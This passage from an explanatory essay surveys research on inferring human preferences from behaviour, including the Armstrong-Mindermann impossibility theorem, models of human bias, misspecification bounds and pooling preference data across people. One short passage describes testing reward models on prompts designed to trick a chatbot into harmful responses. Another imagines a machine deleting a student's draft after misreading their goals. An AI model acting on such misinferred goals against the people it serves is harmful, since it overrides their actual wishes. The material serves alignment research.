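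Such a margin can't be relied on, though, for the mirror image, which reverses the rewards and has the person seek the lowest instead of the highest. A program that searches for the lowest number can be as short as one that searches for the highest, and reversing the signs in a list of rewards doesn't make it longer. Which of the two accounts is shorter may depend on arbitrary features of the programming language, such as whether its designers thought in terms of losses or gains.

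### The part that is still a conjecture

To show that favouring simplicity would mislead an observer, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

One argument is that a sensible account has to specify the size of every mistake. An example is *anchoring*, the effect of irrelevant numbers on people's judgements. In experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of such effects in every situation. The degenerate accounts don't need this information, because the greedy and reflex diners never make a mistake and the perverse diner makes the same one at every step.

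This shows that the sensible account is long, but for the argument to work, it must be longer than the shortest program that reproduces the policy. That program must also be very long, since it has to contain everything the person would ever do. Perhaps the shortest way to predict someone is to work out what they want and then allow for their failings. If so, the shortest program already contains the sensible account, and the reflex pair would be that account plus a few instructions to disguise it as reflexes.

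Armstrong and Mindermann also note that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple procedure for inferring what people want from what they do. They treat this as suggestive, not as proof. It is weak evidence, because physicists haven't finished finding the laws of nature either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide to physics.

Their better argument is that a sensible account of a person's goals and mistakes contains information that the person's policy does not. The psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answer to Allais's puzzle about gambles is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects what people say about their own values. So whoever decides which of the diner's acts were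 mistakes adds information from their own culture, personality and recent history.

A cell-by-cell simulation of the diner's brain would reproduce every choice without marking which parts of the brain are wants and which are errors. The reflex pair could use this simulation unchanged, while the sensible account would also have to specify where to divide it. Natural selection did not require brains to keep wants and errors separate, so the conjecture is probably true. But it is a guess about how brains work, and a proof would first need a definition of "sensible". Armstrong and Mindermann think finding one would nearly solve the whole problem.

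Other measures of simplicity do little better. Penalising running time as well does not exclude the greedy pair. Its program is slow because it consults the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann replace it with one that detects the trick and consults the policy only once. The reflex pair is already fast. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the reflex pair, and limiting that of the behavioural model alone favours the greedy one. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would not exclude a diner who wants nothing on weekdays and at weekends wants to do whatever they happen to do.

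### Doubts about the argument

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the sensible account is written "0" and every other account is enormously long. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same account differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as one likes, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But "He likes cake but he's trying to lose weight" is a very short description of the diner because English speakers already know what liking and trying are. A programmer who gave a machine a language with those concepts built in would be telling it how to separate goals from mistakes.

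The reviewers for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, disagreed about it. One rated its quality, originality and significance as excellent. Another complained that it made strong claims with few supporting facts and no experiments on people, and noted that existing methods perform well even though everyone knows that rewards are ambiguous. The third objected that the regret bound was already in the paper by Everitt and colleagues, and that the draft had not justified its assumption about complexity. The authors' reply persuaded this reviewer on complexity but not on novelty. The published version credits the bound to Everitt and colleagues and presents the complexity claim as a conjecture.

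The objection about novelty concerns who deserves credit, and the result still holds. Experiments on people would not have helped much, because they cannot distinguish between accounts that predict the same behaviour. The point about performance is fair for the tasks researchers use to test these methods, and Christiano concedes the same about driving.

A deeper objection is that people are physical creatures, whereas the theorem allows any mathematical function as a model of behaviour. Veedrac, a commenter Armstrong quotes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, argued that even if simplicity may fail to separate two formulas, it might still separate a physical person who competently pursues something good from one who pursues something bad with perfectly inverted competence. Armstrong answered that having a preference is an interpretation people adopt for a purpose, not a fact about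 the world, much as the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we treat something as a rational agent in order to predict it.

Veedrac replied with an analogy to temperature. A thermometer's scale can give larger numbers to hotter things or to colder ones, and neither scale is simpler, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, the sign of a reward function might be arbitrary even though the liking it represents is real. Veedrac found it hard to believe that any observer who fully understood the mind could doubt that people prefer a happy life to one of pure agony.

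Natural selection wouldn't settle the matter, because perverse people would behave like everyone else and so have just as many children. It is also unclear what a brain scan would show. A neuroscientist who found a signal that rises at the sight of cake and moves the hand towards it would call it desire. A defender of the perverse account could call the same signal dread and say that dread moves this person's hand. This sounds silly because of the other evidence, such as the diner's contented face and reported pleasure. Treating contented faces as signs of liking is an assumption about people, though an excellent one. Veedrac's objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, which covers only what follows from behaviour, but it gives a good reason to use other evidence as well.

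Researchers have also tried restricting the behavioural models to ones a real mind might use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that favouring simple explanations fails, but suggests that a machine may avoid the problem by assuming *resource rationality*, meaning that people pursue their goals as well as their limited time and memory allow. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this idea. They thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection applies to explaining biases as good solutions to ancestral problems, but less clearly to a model of someone who is short of time. Either way, the observer is assuming resource rationality, not inferring it from the data.

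A weaker assumption is that people learn from experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a learner whose choices become, on average, as good as the best available. This rules out a diner who keeps choosing against their own preferences forever. But in general the learner's behaviour reveals only which action they like best in each state, not how the others compare. If the diner's favourite runs out, the machine can't determine what to order instead. Stronger assumptions, such as noisy rationality, let the machine recover more of the reward.

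### Evidence from inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside someone's mind reveals more than their behaviour. Alice and Bob are playing poker, and the shared cards are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, so Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens. Judging by the cards alone, that is one of 990 hands he might hold, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money.

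She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think, from his confidence, that he will probably win. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure she follows, we might find that it calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, which would suggest that she wants money. Or it might estimate her chance of winning from Bob's manner and call when that chance is below one half, which would suggest that she wants Bob.

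We can draw these conclusions only if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest. A computer program might contain a variable called "chance of winning", but Alice's brain has no labels, so someone has to work out which activity represents her estimate and which represents her hopes. Brain data would narrow down the possible behavioural models a good deal, for instance by showing whether she had looked at Bob's face, but someone would still have to interpret what the activity is for. Brain data also make up very little of the human record.

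One could also watch Alice in a hand where she already knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that most onlookers could then tell whether she wanted money or love, because they make many assumptions about people. If she threw away a certain win, we would think she wanted Bob to have the money. Someone who allowed that players might act against their own goals could still say that she wanted the money herself.

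### How people read one another

People distinguish others' goals from their mistakes every day, and they usually agree. Anyone who sees the diner hide the cake behind a newspaper will guess that the diner is embarrassed, and the diner would probably admit it. If no amount of behaviour can separate goals from mistakes, it may seem puzzling that people can do it within minutes of meeting someone.

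Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must rely on shared priors that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these priors *normative assumptions* because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Agreement between observers therefore doesn't show that behaviour alone identified the preferences, since two people with the same built-in assumptions will agree even where the evidence fits several explanations.

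In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong traces these assumptions to an evolved capacity for empathy, which models other creatures as though they were human. This works well for people but not for things like the weather. "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism, but only to someone who can already imagine anger. To a machine without that ability, the sensible account of the diner might look as complicated as the Thor explanation. Armstrong thinks such a machine could have all the world's video feeds and perfect predictions of human behaviour "and still conclude that humans are fully rational".

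Any one person probably learns some of this from observation. Adults tell children that a friend "didn't mean to" or that a brother "only wants attention", and children presumably learn a good deal from such remarks. But a child who learns from them already assumes that the adults describe people's aims correctly. The mirrored account can also explain the remarks, as one more thing that perverse people say.

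The same holds for the human record, which Russell values partly because it contains people's attitudes to what others do. Those attitudes include a huge number of judgements about which acts were deliberate and which were blunders, but a machine can use them only if something outside the record gives it a reason to believe them. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes extracting the assumptions that people already use to interpret each other and giving them to the machine. A reader asked why this should be easier than learning people's values directly. It might be easier because people share these assumptions more widely than they share values. For example, someone who loves cake and someone who hates it can agree that the diner with the newspaper is embarrassed.

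## Assumptions that separate goals from mistakes

Philosophers first met this problem in the study of language. In the 1970s Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand people whose language nobody has translated. A man says "Es regnet" whenever it rains near him. He may mean that it is raining, or he may mean that it is dry and be wrong about the weather every time. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent. Despite the name, Davidson thought interpreters had to make this assumption, because they could not begin without it.

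David Lewis extended the problem, known as *radical interpretation*, to what people want. Lewis's observer has every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of Lewis's principles are that Karl's beliefs and wants should make sense of his behaviour, and that they should be roughly what they ought to be, given the life he has led. Lewis later argued that making sense of behaviour is not enough, since suitably twisted beliefs and wants can do that too. If an account gives Karl a basic desire for a saucer of mud (the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example), the interpreter should count that against the account, however well it fits his behaviour.

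The principle of charity rules out the interpretation that the diner wants to be ill and perversely fails. But interpreters apply it by their own standards, so one who can't imagine wanting solitude will decide that a hermit is making a mistake. The principle also doesn't specify how often people make mistakes, and a machine needs that figure or a way to learn it.

### Better than chance

A very weak form of charity assumes only that people get more of what they want than they would by choosing at random. This rules out the mirrored account, because choices that earn more than random ones under a reward function earn less than random ones under its negative.

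This assumption rules out little else. Suppose the diner takes cake at lunch, skips the gym and goes to bed at ten, and each choice was either what the diner wanted or a mistake. There are eight possible combinations. If at least two of the choices were what the diner wanted, four combinations remain, one with no mistakes and three with a single mistake. With 99 such choices, assuming that most were what the diner wanted would still leave half of the combinations. The remaining combinations always include the greedy account, under which the diner never makes a mistake.

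A stronger version of this assumption is that people do better than chance on *every* choice, not just overall. This let Alice recover Bob's ranking from pairs. But it rules out systematic mistakes, so it implies that a diner who usually takes the cake prefers it.

### Noisy rationality and confident errors

The formula for noisy rationality lets an observer infer how strong preferences are as well as their order, apart from the ambiguity that potential shaping leaves. Rohin Shah, who has studied how machines might learn human biases, defended the formula in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He said that a useful model has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and that noisy rationality is a sensible way to do both.

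The formula treats mistakes as random slips, so it gives wrong answers when people err in the same direction each time. Suppose someone with frequent headaches chooses between two remedies at the same price. They are wrong about which is stronger, so they take the worse one 90 per cent of the time. With the noise set at 1, a noisily rational model assigns the worse remedy a utility log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 units higher than that of the better one.

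More observations make the estimate more precise, but its sign is still wrong. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to throw the estimate off, is 1/√(0.9 × 0.1 × *n*) after *n* choices. That gives 0.33 after 100 choices and 0.033 after 10,000.

Starting out nearly certain of the truth doesn't help for long. Suppose the observer begins with odds of a million to one that the other remedy is better by 2.20 units. After ten headaches, nine of them treated with the worse remedy, the evidence has shifted the odds by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million, so the observer now favours the wrong answer by about 43 to 1.

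A different kind of observation could help. If the person switches remedies after reading the results of a drug trial, no fixed difference in value can explain their choices both before and after, so the observer has a reason to doubt the model. But the observer could watch the person treat thousands of headaches before that day and find no reason to doubt it, because the model predicts those choices perfectly well.

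In a 2017 blog post, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans list several ways to misread a person's behaviour. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill or want its side effects. Someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, the observer must decide whether the blow counts as an action before inferring the pilot's values from it.

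Their most worrying case is a person who does something boring for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes the person enjoys the boring activity predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that accounts for the plan could predict all 100, but it would do worse than the first model if small errors about how the plan works made it wrong on two days. Choosing the model that predicts best can therefore favour the one that is wrong about the goal.

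### Biases written in by hand

An observer can build what psychologists know about human error into the model. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2016 for false beliefs and for temptation. In one imagined case, a person sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An observer using a noisily rational model would take this as evidence that the person likes doughnuts best. With their model, the observer can also infer that the person preferred the café but gave in when the doughnuts were close.

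The usual model of temptation is *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward *r* that arrives in *t* days is worth *r*/(1 + *kt*) now. If *k* is 0.2, 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 15.3 dollars now and 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 14.3, so a person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the 100 dollars is available immediately and worth 100, while the 110 dollars is still a day away and worth only 91.7, so they take the smaller sum. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because a day's delay always reduces value by the same proportion.

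*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between naive people who discount like this, who don't foresee the temptation, and sophisticated ones, who foresee it and take a longer route to avoid it. An observer with the right model can infer from the detour both what tempts the person and that the person would rather not give in.

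Steinhardt and Evans tested the approach on a simulated procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. The effort counts as a loss of 1 unit, and the observer has to infer how much she values finishing. After she has waited six days, a model that assumes she is noisily rational gives a very high probability that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she does the work, the model treats all her behaviour as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

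But the observer has to choose the right bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The likely explanation is the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long things take. An observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

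Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much such errors matter in *Human irrationality*. They simulated people with various biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. Treating a biased person as noisily rational sometimes left the observer further from the truth than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong severity often did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than assuming noisy rationality.

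Biased people can even be more informative than rational ones. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. The observer's probability for the true reward function rose from 25 to 50 per cent, by a logarithmic average. To learn this much, the observer needed an exact model of the driver's short-sightedness.

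Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because they could not check inferred preferences for real people. To know what their volunteers wanted, they would already have needed to know how the volunteers made mistakes. The list of biases is far from complete. Skalse and Abate say that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

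Researchers who write models by hand also decide what counts as a bias. A person who planned to wait but takes 100 dollars today may be giving in to temptation, or may want the money more now than they expected to. Psychologists can measure the reversal, but calling it a mistake assumes that the earlier preference is the one that counts.

### Learning mistakes from known goals

An observer who knows what someone wants can see their mistakes. Most chess players want to win, for example, so their losses show how they go wrong. Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn a person's errors from such cases and then use that knowledge to infer unknown goals in other cases.

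They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some made no mistakes, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or too cautious, with or without random noise. The machine was given behaviour from 8,000 grids. In one version, it was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. It trained a neural network to reproduce the behaviour in those grids, then searched for the rewards in the other 1,000 that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. Another version had no reward data. It started with a network that imitated a flawless planner, then adjusted both the network and the rewards to fit the behaviour.

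The table shows what share of the best possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve kinds of people.

| What the machine assumed | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| People make no mistakes | 67% |
| People are noisily rational | 80% |
| People are close to flawless, with errors to be learned | 86% |
| People err as they do where their goals are known | 90% |
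| Neither known goals nor near-flawless planning | 3% |

Learning people's errors worked better on average than assuming a standard model, but not for every kind of person. The networks also planned less accurately than an exact planning program. For someone who made no mistakes, the exact program recovered 98 per cent of the reward, while the network that learned from known goals recovered only 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that such losses outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, at least with the networks of 2019. Because the losses came from the tools, they are weak evidence about whether the idea is sound.

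The last row supports the impossibility theorem. The version that did not start near good planning learned almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted behaviour in new grids better than the other versions did. It correctly predicted 72 per cent of the flawless planner's actions, against 64 per cent for the version that started from good planning.

Outside a grid, it is harder to find cases where the observer already knows what someone's goal is. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If someone maximises expected utility and wants to win, two tickets are worth twice as much to them as one, whatever the prize is worth to them. But the observer still has to assume that people want to win, which may be false, for example when someone playing chess with a six-year-old loses on purpose.

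The method also assumes that people make the same errors in the new task as in the old one. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It is plausible when both tasks take place on grids, but someone's errors at chess are probably a poor guide to their errors in choosing whom to marry.

### People who learn

The headache sufferer might eventually notice which remedy works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* turns this hope into a precise assumption about the person's regret. In the simplest case there is one repeated choice, with rewards between 0 and 1. The person's regret after *T* choices must satisfy

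max Σ *R*(*a*) − Σ *R*(*aₜ*) ≤ *f*(*T*),

where the first sum is what the best single option would have earned, the second is what the person's actual choices earned, and *f*(*T*) grows more slowly than *T*. If *f*(*T*) is √*T*, the person misses at most 10 units in 100 choices and at most 100 in 10,000, so the average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

A machine can then do nearly as well as the person by always choosing what the person chose last time. The theorem bounds its regret by 1 + *f*(*T*). The machine can't generally learn more than the person's favourite, because someone who has cake every day satisfies the assumption whether they love only cake or like every dessert equally.

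A stronger assumption identifies the rest. Suppose a person is noisily rational about their current *estimates* of the rewards, and the total error in those estimates over time also grows more slowly than *T*. A machine that knows how noisy the person's choices are can then count how often they have chosen each option and convert the frequencies into rewards. Early mistakes stay in the count, but later choices outnumber them. If the total error grows like √*T*, the machine's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*.

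More data fixes the problem of a wrong belief here, but only because the person corrects the belief first. The learner in the model sees the reward from each choice immediately, but in real life a headache that would have gone in an hour anyway makes both remedies look effective. Even professional tennis players, with thousands of serves to learn from, seem to have kept some mistaken beliefs about their own serves. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, so they have little chance to improve their estimates by averaging outcomes.

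### Asking people, and deciding which choices count

People often know that they have made a mistake, so a machine could ask them. In a 2022 experiment, the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When people's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, many changed the choices to fit the rule. Their first choices therefore look like errors by their own standards, and the experimenters did not have to decide what is rational.

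Asking people which of their choices were mistakes works best when they understand the rule and their judgement doesn't change. A diner who promises in January to give up cake regards eating it in February as a lapse, but by February may regard the promise as silly. Someone then has to decide which judgement to accept. Hindsight also distorts these judgements, since people who lose a sensible bet tend to call it a mistake.

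People can also be wrong about why they chose something. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. A person's explanation is still useful evidence, but the observer needs to model how people explain their choices as well as how they make them.

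The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to do without a theory of what people really want. Their 2009 framework describes each choice by the available options and the circumstances, such as the time of day or which option is the default. One option counts as unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the diner orders fruit when choosing in the morning and cake when choosing at the table, neither counts as unambiguously better.

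This approach is cautious and needs few assumptions, but it can support fewer conclusions as the record grows. It relies on claims that a person never chooses one option over another, and once an observation has contradicted such a claim, later ones can't restore it. Over a lifetime of lunches, most people will at some time have picked almost everything on the menu over almost everything else.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an observer to discard some choices, especially where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks the wrong way before stepping into the road, which doesn't show that the visitor wants to be run over. Evidence about attention, memory or perception can justify leaving such a choice out. It is less clear what would justify leaving out the diner's choices at the table, where the diner can see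 and smell the food. The observer would infer that the diner prefers fruit after discarding those choices, or cake after discarding the morning choices instead.

### How wrong a model can be

Every behavioural model of people will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far the inferred reward function is from the true one. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A model is robust to an error if the rewards it infers always stay within a chosen distance of the true ones.

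Assuming the wrong amount of noise does no harm on this measure. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the order of policies stays the same after changing the unit of reward, adding potential shaping, or moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. An observer who assumes twice the true noise infers rewards twice as large, which changes only the unit. More generally, the assumption of noisy rationality is robust to exactly those errors that make people act like noisily rational people with slightly different rewards. The headache sufferer's error is not one of these, because it makes them act like a noisily rational person with the opposite rewards.

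A slightly wrong discount factor can badly distort the inferred reward function. Suppose someone decides each day whether to spend the night at the flat or the cottage. Choosing the cottage is worth 1 unit more to them, wherever they are. Their discount factor is 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.51. Under this assumption, a reward function could fit their behaviour perfectly even if it included a deposit of 510 for entering the cottage and a refund of 1,000 for leaving it, because the discounted refund, 0.51 × 1,000, cancels the deposit.

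If a machine plans for this person with the correct discount factor, the refund is worth only 500 on the day before, so the deposit is 10 units too large. The machine calculates that the flat is better by 9 units, although the person prefers the cottage by 1. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can cause failures like this, whichever discount factor the machine plans with.

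The same goes for the transition rule. Suppose an observer believes a road gets drivers home before dark exactly half the time. Rewards of 1,000 for arriving before dark and −1,000 for arriving after would then add nothing to the road's value on average, so the drivers' behaviour can't rule those rewards out. If the true chance is 51 per cent, they add 20 units.

Both examples depend on hidden rewards far larger than anything the person visibly cares about. With a refund of 50 instead of 1,000, the error in the first example would be half a unit and the machine would still choose the cottage. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that these are worst cases, and that excluding such rewards in advance might avoid them. But the observer would then have to be sure that the true reward was not among those excluded.

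They also show that even a tiny error in measuring behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. Such a reversal may do little harm. Someone who takes tea 50.1 per cent of the time may seem to prefer coffee slightly, but they lose very little if a machine brings them coffee. The scale of 0 to 1 doesn't measure how much the person cares.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. To do so, they have to distort the person's behaviour in exactly the actions the observer happened to see, and they think such a distortion is unlikely in practice.

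Their positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that as someone wants a thing more, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/*c* times the gap between the model's predictions and the person's behaviour, where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. If the model uses the wrong discount factor, the gap is at most proportional to the error in that factor and to the largest reward allowed, which is why a cap on rewards matters so much.

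Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the behaviour best, which is rarely true, and don't establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it doesn't. They also measure the difference between rewards by squared error, which can be small even when two rewards rank everything in opposite orders. Their result therefore suits problems where the observer already knows the general form of the reward and has only a few numbers left to estimate.

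Hong and colleagues' test with real people was such a problem. Ten volunteers played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The observer knew that they wanted to land on the pad but didn't know where the pad was. As the researchers made the behavioural model less like a nearly perfect pilot and more like the volunteers, the inferred position got steadily closer to the true one. They could check this because they had chosen the pad's position. Researchers don't set the goal of a person deciding whether to leave a job, so it would be much harder to tell whether a better model of that person's mistakes had led to a better account of what they want.

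## Pooling decisions across people and across a lifetime

To infer someone's preferences from a rare decision, such as whether to leave a job, an observer has to pool it with other decisions. Pooling across people assumes that they are alike enough (the fifth premise), and pooling across one person's life assumes that their preferences are stable enough to find (the first premise).

Pooling can work even when people differ. Suppose a railway offers each traveller one faster train, at an extra charge it picks at random, and never sees that traveller again. If 70 per cent accept at £10 and 40 per cent at £20, 30 per cent must value the saved time at between £10 and £20. With enough different charges, the railway can work out how many travellers value the time at any given sum, but not how much any one of them values it. This works because anyone who would pay £20 would also pay £10, so each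 traveller can be described by a single number, the most they would pay.

### Three groups that no average describes

Rankings of several options don't follow such a simple pattern. Suppose a population consists of three equal groups.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can be circular even when each person's ranking is consistent. For example, two thirds of people might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the 1780s that this could happen in elections.

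An observer who treats all the answers as coming from one noisily rational person must give each option a single utility. Each option is chosen in two thirds of its comparisons with one alternative and one third with the other, or half overall, so the best-fitting utilities are all equal. The observer concludes that people are indifferent between the three options, even though none of them is.

The poor fit should be a warning, because the model predicts an even split on every pair and the actual split is two to one. No single utility function can match those figures. Under noisy rationality, odds of two to one for A over B and two to one for B over C imply four to one for A over C, but the observed odds are two to one for C over A. An observer who expects people to be erratic may still not investigate the mismatch.

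If the observer can question the same people more than once, the groups are easy to find. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must have the first ranking in the table. Two answers from each person are therefore enough to count how many people hold each of the six rankings, as long as the observer varies which two pairs people see. Three answers reveal each person's ranking.

If the observer sees each person only once, the observer learns only the share of people who prefer one option to the other in each pair. In this example, the shares are enough to identify people's rankings, provided that everyone has a fixed ranking and answers without error. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, so each person agrees with at most two. Each majority contains two thirds of the people, so people agree with two majorities on average. Everyone must therefore agree with exactly two, and only the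 three rankings in the table meet that condition.

This reasoning fails as soon as people make mistakes. If one answer in ten is a mistake, the majorities shrink from 67 to 63 per cent. They would also be 63 per cent if nobody made mistakes but one person in ten held one of the other three rankings, each equally common.

It also fails for most other shares. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of options. Half of them may rank the options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which makes B everyone's second choice. Or half may rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, which makes B the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other. Someone choosing one option for the whole population would want to know whether B was a compromise or divisive, and single answers could not show which, however many were collected.

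Diaries and supermarket loyalty cards record many decisions by the same person, while election results give totals and anonymous reviews give single opinions from people who may never appear in the data again.

### What standard preference learning computes

Companies that build chatbots pool people's answers in much this way. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and usually fit a noisily rational model to the answers as if they all came from one person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the consequences of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data. It includes who is answering, their mood and how they understood the question.

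They proved that, with unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, such a learner ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. In the example of the three groups, every option scores one half.

A ranking by Borda count depends on which options are on the list. Suppose 60 per cent of people like tea best, then coffee, then decaffeinated coffee, and the other 40 per cent like coffee best, then decaffeinated, then tea. If the list contains only tea and coffee, tea wins by 60 to 40. Adding decaffeinated coffee, which nobody likes best, makes coffee the winner. Coffee then scores 70 per cent, the average of the 40 per cent who prefer it to tea and the 100 per cent who prefer it to decaffeinated, while tea still scores 60 per cent.

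The tea drinkers could prevent this by pretending to prefer decaffeinated coffee to ordinary coffee, which would cut coffee's score to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback to chatbots have the same incentive to misreport what they want.

Pooling also loses information about how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer American students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and lose 1 unit each from reading about the grant, while the rest gain 10 each. The information is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units to the average user, yet four out of five comparisons go against it. If the poorer students gained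 only 3 units each, the average would be −0.2, but the comparisons would be the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Pooling gives the right order if the differences between people act like random noise that affects every option in the same way. The Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about other advice. Offering the students gambles wouldn't solve the problem either, because choices between gambles measure each student's utilities in that student's own unit and can't show whether one student's unit is as large as another's.

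The remedy proposed in the paper, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a range of values instead of a single one. In its simplest version, option *a* has an average value μ*ₐ* and a spread σ*ₐ*, and the probability that someone prefers *a* to *b* is

Φ((μ*ₐ* − μ*ᵦ*) / √(σ*ₐ*² + σ*ᵦ*²)),

where Φ converts a distance from the average into a probability, using the normal bell curve. A wide spread suggests that something outside the data is affecting people's answers about that option. More data would not necessarily narrow it, since it measures disagreement and not the learner's ignorance.

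The researchers tested this on pairs of chatbot responses. People had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the learner was not told which. When models were trained on only one kind of judgement, the responses accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in value for helpfulness and 77 per cent for harmlessness. When the two kinds were mixed, the figure fell to 53 per cent, so the method had detected that the learner was missing information.

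They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A standard model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. A distributional model that judged each response by a value near the bottom of its range made the same mistake for only 13 per cent, and was almost as good at recognising helpful responses to ordinary questions. This precaution is useful when one of the hidden standards is safety. But the method treats the values of different options as independent. In the example of the three groups, it therefore couldn't record that the people who like A best are the ones who like C least, which someone could learn only by questioning the same person twice.

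### How much people share

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest attempt to find out how far moral preferences agree around the world. In an online game, players chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. Players from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

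Each session had 13 dilemmas, almost all drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The game varied nine features, such as the number of characters, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because the features varied largely at random, the researchers could estimate each one's effect separately.

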